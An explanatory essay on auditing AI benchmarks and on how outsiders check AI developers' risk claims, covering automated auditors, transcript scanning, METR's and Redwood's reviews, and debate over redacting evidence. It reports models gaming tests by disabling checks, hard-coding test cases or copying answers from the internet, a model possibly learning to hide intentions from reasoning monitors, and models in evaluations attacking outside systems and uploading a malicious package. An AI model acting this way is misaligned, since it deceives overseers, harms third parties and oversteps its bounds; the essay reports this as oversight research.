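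ScienceAgentBench's developers confirmed 12 faults that BenchGuard had found. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 10 of the 12 (83.3%) from the task files alone, and 11 (91.7%) when it also had an agent's program, result and log. With the same additions, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 each went from seven to ten. These percentages are not detection rates for the whole benchmark, because the 12 include only faults that BenchGuard itself found.

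Tu and colleagues could test BenchGuard better on BIXBench, a biology benchmark, because experts had already corrected 24 faults in 50 of its tasks without using the tool. Using the task files alone, Opus 4.6 found 13 of the 24, and five models together found 20. The extra material here was only a summary of what an agent had done. Adding it raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's count from 11 to 16 but made Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro worse, and the combined total rose only to 21.

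The five models produced 383 findings on those 50 tasks. Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 that didn't match any of the experts' corrections and judged 24 to be strong candidates for real faults. These 24 covered five separate problems. The review took less than an hour, so the false alarms took little time to deal with.

### An audit of 168 benchmarks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea much more widely. Its tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent that opens a benchmark's files and inspects each task. Without using transcripts, it audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major fault in 25.7% of them. A fault is major if even an expert couldn't work out from the instructions what would pass, or if the grader is too strict, is too lenient or checks the wrong thing.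 Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate, at 42.2%.

To validate the tool, Wang and colleagues compared its findings with faults that other people had identified. In Terminal-Bench 2, where it had transcripts, the tool found 14 of the 21 faults for which the maintainers had proposed repairs, or 17 counting partial matches. It also found 10 of the 12 identified faults in ScienceAgentBench and 15 of the 24 in BIXBench, about as many as BenchGuard did with the same model.

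The team then checked 56 of the major findings from the audit without transcripts, and judged 73% to be right and another 18% partly right. If the 73% rate held for all the major findings, about 19% of the tasks would have a real major fault, plus any that the tool missed. But the 56 came from 12 prominent benchmarks that developers use to support capability claims, so the check only weakly supports the figure on safety. In one safety benchmark, PrefCleanBench, the tool flagged 115 of 116 tasks, so either the tasks share a single fault or the tool misinterpreted the benchmark.

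Earlier reviews of three of the same benchmarks reached quite different numbers:

| Benchmark | Major faults, according to Auto Benchmark Audit | Faulty tasks, according to an earlier review |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4% | At least 16% (OpenAI) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 12% | 34% (OpenAI's engineers) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27% | 15% (the organisers) |

Some of the disagreement comes from the reviewers' different standards. Even so, the tool reported major faults in only 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and minor ones in another 36, well short of OpenAI's 82. The tool had only the task files, without the failed o3 attempts that OpenAI used.

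Transcripts made the tool more sensitive. On the benchmarks it audited both with and without them, the share of tasks in which it reported major faults was about 8.5 percentage points higher with transcripts. Without transcripts, it flagged as major, on average, only 53% of the faults it called major with them. The team checked 25 major findings from the SWE-bench Verified audit with transcripts and judged 92% to be right, so the extra findings don't seem to be mostly false alarms.

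An audit without transcripts costs about 60 cents a task, so an outsider could check a 500-task benchmark for a few hundred dollars. An evaluator that publishes only its tasks and graders can therefore expect outsiders to find many of the faults, but probably not most of the ones OpenAI found.

Some faults are in the agent rather than the benchmark. Kirgis (2025) reports in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* that the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on nine benchmarks, ran an automated analysis on 2,184 of its runs. Transcript analysis led the team to a data leak in one of its τ-bench agents, which worked from a file of example conversations that included some from the test. An audit of only τ-bench's task files would have missed the leak, because it was in the agent's files. In December 2025, the team announced on the leaderboard's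 page *TAU-bench Airline* that it had removed that agent's results.

### What evaluators found in their own logs

Evaluators can scan transcripts without publishing them. Anthropic has searched its own logs, and so have two government institutes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which had attempted 71 private hacking challenges ten times. When the team plotted the lengths of the transcripts, about 30% of those from one model, B4, stood out at around 800 messages each. In these runs, 95% of B4's messages were refusals, which it typically entered into the tool for submitting answers. It used that tool 60,000 times in its 710 attempts. Its score alone would have made it look worse at hacking than it may have been, because it hadn't really tried in the runs where it kept refusing.

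The team found this with a chart and some reading, but used an AI scanner to look for subtler signs, such as an agent claiming that a task was impossible. Checking one message at a time worked better than giving the scanner a whole transcript. Checking 90 failed runs for one such statement cost about £30. At that price, checking all 6,390 runs for ten statements would cost about £21,000, though successful runs are shorter and would cost less.

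Readers can find a small inconsistency by comparing the team's full report with the AI Security Institute's summary of it. In the summary, the institute wrote that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another triggered its developer's policy warnings in 30%. The full report gives both figures for the same model, B5. The summary leaves out B4's refusal rate of 30%, which was the more serious problem.

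CAISI used its scanner to look for cheating in logs it had collected for other purposes. Besides o3's two lookups of newer code, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench challenge with an answer from the internet, and one in which o3 had. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of the 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by disabling checks in the code or writing special cases for the tests. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models CAISI examined tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer, and none succeeded. Because people confirmed each successful case, few should be false alarms, but CAISI acknowledges that its scanner may have missed others.

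The evaluators caught these faults without publishing the logs, but publishing them might still have helped others. UK AISI kept the models anonymous, so other evaluators can't tell whether they have tested B4 and got the same refusals. Outsiders could also have checked the AI scans' results, which the team had only spot-checked.

CAISI's experience is better evidence for release. Other users of SWE-bench Verified had reported a loophole that let agents read a repository's later history, so CAISI searched its logs for agents doing this. It also read transcripts posted by other evaluators and learned that they had run the benchmark without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it. CAISI couldn't have learned of that difference from its own logs. It has since decided to run its coding evaluations offline.

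### Whether scanners share blind spots

A scanner is often the same kind of model as the agent it checks, and sometimes the same model. Dubois and colleagues warn that AI graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 produced many of the transcripts they later scanned for Mohl and colleagues. The team published some of those transcripts, so an outsider could test whether each scanner was more lenient with its own runs.

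In one encouraging example from CVE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a program using a secret key it remembered from training. A scanner that also knew the key might have failed to flag this as unusual, but both scanners flagged it, including Sonnet 4.6, which has the same developer as Opus.

The catch rates give a rougher check of whether the two scanners miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 missed 75% of the unclear answer formats and Sonnet 4.6 missed 55%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 41%, so together they would catch 59%. They caught 61%. For leaked answers, they would catch 83% if their misses were independent, but they caught 75%. In the development set, where people hadn't seen the scanners' output, they would catch 75% of the leaks, but they caught 62%. The samples are small, but the two models seem to overlook some of the same leaks.

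BenchGuard's five models also tended to miss the same faults. If their misses on BIXBench had been independent, all five would have missed about one of the 24 faults, but all five missed the same four. On three of those four, the models pointed to the right part of the task without identifying the exact problem. Their strengths differed, however, and only GPT-5.4 reported that BIXBench's AI judges might reject valid alternative methods. An outsider who can afford only two scans should probably use models from different companies.

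The researchers counted only faults that a person had confirmed, so these comparisons leave out any that people missed too. Planting faults avoids this problem only if the faults are realistic. When Mohl and colleagues planted an answer and told the agent to reveal that it had access, the scanners almost always detected this. Agents rarely say they have found a leaked answer, so this result shows little about how well scanners would catch an agent that doesn't mention it.

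## Findings by outsiders given private access

An AI developer that won't publish its evidence can still show it to a few outsiders, who may see material it would never release, such as results for models it hasn't launched. Everyone else then has to rely on what those outsiders are allowed to report.

### METR's reviews of two risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it rates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe and explains its ratings. One section covers the danger that automated research by AI will speed up AI development so much that people can't keep it safe. METR reviewed that section twice in 2026.

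In the February report, Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, citing a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The error was small but definite, and a reader who saw only Anthropic's summary of the survey could hardly have spotted it. METR's larger objection was that the survey had too few respondents and too coarse a choice of answers to show much about the risk. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but still agreed with its conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

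In an updated version of the review, METR (2026) noted that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

The second review covered Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

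The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

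Anthropic's public sentence was literally correct, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was misleading because readers would have thought the company was further from its threshold than it privately believed. Only someone who read both the public and private versions of the report could have discovered this.

### What METR saw in the autumn

METR published a much larger study on the same day, November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data about training such as the computing power used in each area, and its own forecasts. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

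Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

METR used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR published these alternatives alongside its main figure, so readers can follow part of its reasoning and see how much the result depends on its choices.

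Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. Internal data on the scores of unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain.

The rest of the evidence is harder to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could say where a redaction mattered, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Such evidence benefits from more readers, because a second team might have interpreted it differently.

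Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This is one of the most important findings but also one of the hardest to check because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

### How Anthropic and others responded

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be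 ideal".

Anthropic had already written in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have hastened that statement, but Anthropic was close to making it anyway.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) immediately used METR's numbers in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which forecasts how soon AI will replace human AI researchers. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, it multiplies the pace by about 2^0.8, or 1.7, much more than they had expected. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance that AI would reach that level before 2029. They all now thought it would probably happen in 2027.

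The forecasters who used METR's estimates introduced them with the words "if they're right" and asked readers to correct any mistakes in the forecasters' own modelling. Readers can correct the forecast, but not the redacted evidence it depends on. A mistake in METR's judgement could therefore spread through many later forecasts before anyone could notice it.

### Redwood's review of an OpenAI study

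Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, had less access to OpenAI's evidence than METR had to Anthropic's. The evidence concerned the reasoning that some models write out before answering, which developers read for signs of bad intentions. If a model's reward in training depends on this reasoning, the model may learn to leave out anything that would worry developers.

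While training several recent models, OpenAI mistakenly let some of the AI graders that helped set rewards see the models' reasoning as well as their answers. It discovered this with software it had built to search past training for such cases. OpenAI then investigated whether the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, and concluded that any effect was probably small.

Its two main arguments were that graders that saw the reasoning gave about the same rewards as graders that didn't, and that the models' scores on a test of how well their reasoning reveals their behaviour stayed about the same during the affected training.

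Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* agreed that these results rule out a large, easily measured effect, but found the evidence too weak to rule out a small effect that still mattered. ("CoT" is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, and "RL" is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of its affected training runs, and the grader penalizes it only in those runs. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Neither of OpenAI's measurements would be likely to detect this change.

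OpenAI had also run experiments in which similar training failed to change various features of a model's reasoning. Redwood found these convincing for the features OpenAI had tested, but a rare admission of bad intentions might disappear sooner than, say, a habit of sounding unsure. Redwood said OpenAI's evidence as a whole had removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused.

Redwood made a small arithmetic mistake in this example. Affected runs made up 1.5% of the total for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and Redwood multiplied 1.5% by 0.1% to get 0.00015 instead of 0.000015. Redwood guesses in a footnote that the whole training run might have covered ten trillion tokens, in which case the example would involve 150 million tokens rather than 1.5 billion. Its argument still holds, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how little training would be enough, but the corrected example supports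 it less strongly. Readers can catch the error because Redwood published its calculation.

OpenAI gave Redwood an early draft and discussed it with them. Redwood struggled to evaluate important claims because the draft left out crucial facts. OpenAI then added answers to all of Redwood's most important questions, so every later reader had more to check. But it withheld the total amount of reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive, and its reason for thinking Redwood's scenario unlikely. Redwood wrote that a reader who suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking its evidence should find the study "absolutely not convincing".

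Redwood also had an interest in the result. It used the review to try out this kind of work and invited other AI companies to request one. A reviewer that wants more of this work has some reason to be agreeable, but it also has to show that its reviews find problems.

### Rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published their findings. The testers had access to the models through the same kind of interface that customers use, but not to the other company's internal evidence.

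OpenAI's researchers were given private access to a rival's models and tested whether users could talk models out of their safety rules. When they inspected the results, they found that the automatic grader had made errors. The published comparison would have been less reliable if they had trusted the scores. However, the grader was OpenAI's own, so the company had found a fault in its own test, using new material from the rival's models. Private access to a developer's model doesn't give a tester access to the evidence behind that developer's claims.

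Each company had a commercial reason to make the other look worse. It could do so without falsifying anything, by choosing tests on which its own models did well or by reading its rival's failures less carefully than its own. But each knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, and an unfair report could invite another in return. That should discourage crude attacks, but it could also encourage both sides to be polite, and readers couldn't tell from either report alone which effect was stronger.

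### A search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic found a more serious fault by searching its own records. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, reports that the search turned up four cybersecurity evaluations in which the company's models had reached the open internet. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code. An internal research model attacked other people's systems.

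These were faults in the test environment, like the forgotten configuration file in Cybench, but the models' mistakes had consequences outside the test. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on July 30, 2026. It didn't find the fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems in January, until August.

Outsiders couldn't have found these cases from published transcripts, because Anthropic hadn't published them. Even if it had, people couldn't have read them all. Reading 481 million transcripts at one minute each would take about 4,000 years of full-time work. A scanner can process that many, but if it wrongly flagged only one transcript in a thousand, it would produce 481,000 false alarms.

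Giving outsiders a sample wouldn't have helped much either. Suppose one incident left evidence in 100 transcripts. A random 1% of the collection would have a 63% chance of including at least one, but the reviewer would have to find it among 4.8 million others. If the incident appeared in a single transcript, the chance would be 1%.

Outsiders had other ways to notice the problem. The same outside partner built all four evaluations, and anyone with access to the test environment could have checked before the first run whether it could reach the internet. The owners of the affected systems might have seen the attacks in their records, and security researchers often examine new packages on PyPI. But anyone who noticed an attack would have had trouble linking it to an Anthropic evaluation. For this kind of fault, early access to the environment would probably have helped a reviewer more than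 later access to millions of transcripts.

Anthropic also took a long time to notice another fault, which shows that insiders can miss problems even when they can see all the data. In its August risk report, the company disclosed that the classifiers screening its models' use had a gap for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account. The discovery led the company to revise an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons.

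### Cotra's case for publishing evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that outside reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She notes that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so a reviewer who reports only that a company's safety measures are adequate is giving an opinion on an unsettled scientific question.

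She expects three benefits from publication. Companies could learn enough about one another's safety methods to copy and test them, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors. The debate could include scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain less from going faster than the companies' employees do. Readers could also judge the reviewers, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly reviewer.

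Cotra thinks readers would still have to trust a reviewer not to invent evidence, but could judge for themselves what the evidence meant. Her example is METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI site Hugging Face. METR published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code, which Cotra attributes to limited staff time and the need to remove companies' confidential information. She thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could.

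That may be true of the findings METR reported, but errors could go undetected because the prompts and code are missing. A scanner's instructions affect what it finds, as CAISI learned when its scanner mistook legitimate solutions for cheating. If METR's prompts led a model to overlook some kind of behaviour, readers of the report could not tell. METR's own penalty term, by contrast, was in public code, where someone could have found it.

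Six weeks after Cotra's article, METR published the November assessment without most of its best evidence. Cotra hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. The estimates and ranges in the public report were enough for her to conclude that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, but she couldn't check whether the redacted material supported those figures.

### The case against publishing

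Cotra's first benefit is that companies would learn from one another's safety work, while McCandlish's objection reflects Anthropic's worry that they would learn how to build stronger models faster. A company could try to publish the safety details and withhold the rest, but sometimes the same detail is useful for both purposes. To judge whether the accident was harmless, Redwood needed to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which any competitor would also like to know.

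A company can use this argument to protect its profits, but it also has some merit on safety grounds alone. Publishing the evidence of faster progress could increase the danger if it let every other developer speed up too. The argument is stronger for methods than for results, because it is less clear how a competitor would benefit from seeing, for example, how many employees gave each answer in a survey.

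Publishing test questions can contaminate later tests, which is a good reason to keep them private, as METR does with most of its tasks. That reason doesn't apply to interview notes or a chart of past computing power, because no model will be tested on them. Security is a stronger reason to withhold some material. Transcripts in which a model breaks into real systems could contain a working attack method and details about the victims.

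Private reviewers can also check whether redactions are reasonable. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed what Anthropic had removed from the public version. This at least gives readers an outsider's opinion on whether the company hid something important. The amount hidden also depends on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined the danger from AI agents used inside the companies. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

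When evidence has to stay secret, a company could give two teams the same access and have them report without consulting each other. If both teams had estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled, readers would have had more reason to believe it, though both teams could still have overlooked the same thing. If one had estimated a factor of 1.3 and the other a factor of 3, readers would have seen how much the result depended on METR's judgement.

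### Who pays and chooses the reviewers

Anthropic didn't pay METR for the November assessment, though it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR's website lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have provided it with access and tokens. Refusing payment removes the most direct reason to be lenient, a reason that mattered a great deal among the pollution auditors in Gujarat. But the companies still decide who gets access, and METR can't do this work without it.

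The terms of access have varied widely, even between METR and Anthropic in one autumn. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment based mainly on information from the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| METR's work | What it saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
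|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment review (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| Research assessment (November) | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |

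METR disclosed each of these arrangements, and its criticism of both risk reports shows that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic sends it. But a company's right to veto publication makes the published record hard to interpret. If a company blocked a critical review, readers might never learn it existed, and the published reviews would look more favourable than the full set. The November terms were better in this respect because they allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

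*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, while questions remain about the evaluators' independence. Private reviews also depend on employees who are willing to speak frankly. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

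Gujarat addressed this problem by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund. AI companies could similarly pay into a fund that chose the reviewers and guaranteed them a minimum level of access. Random assignment would be difficult because so few groups are qualified, and someone would still have to decide which trade secrets a reviewer could publish. But a company could no longer avoid a demanding reviewer by inviting a different one next time.
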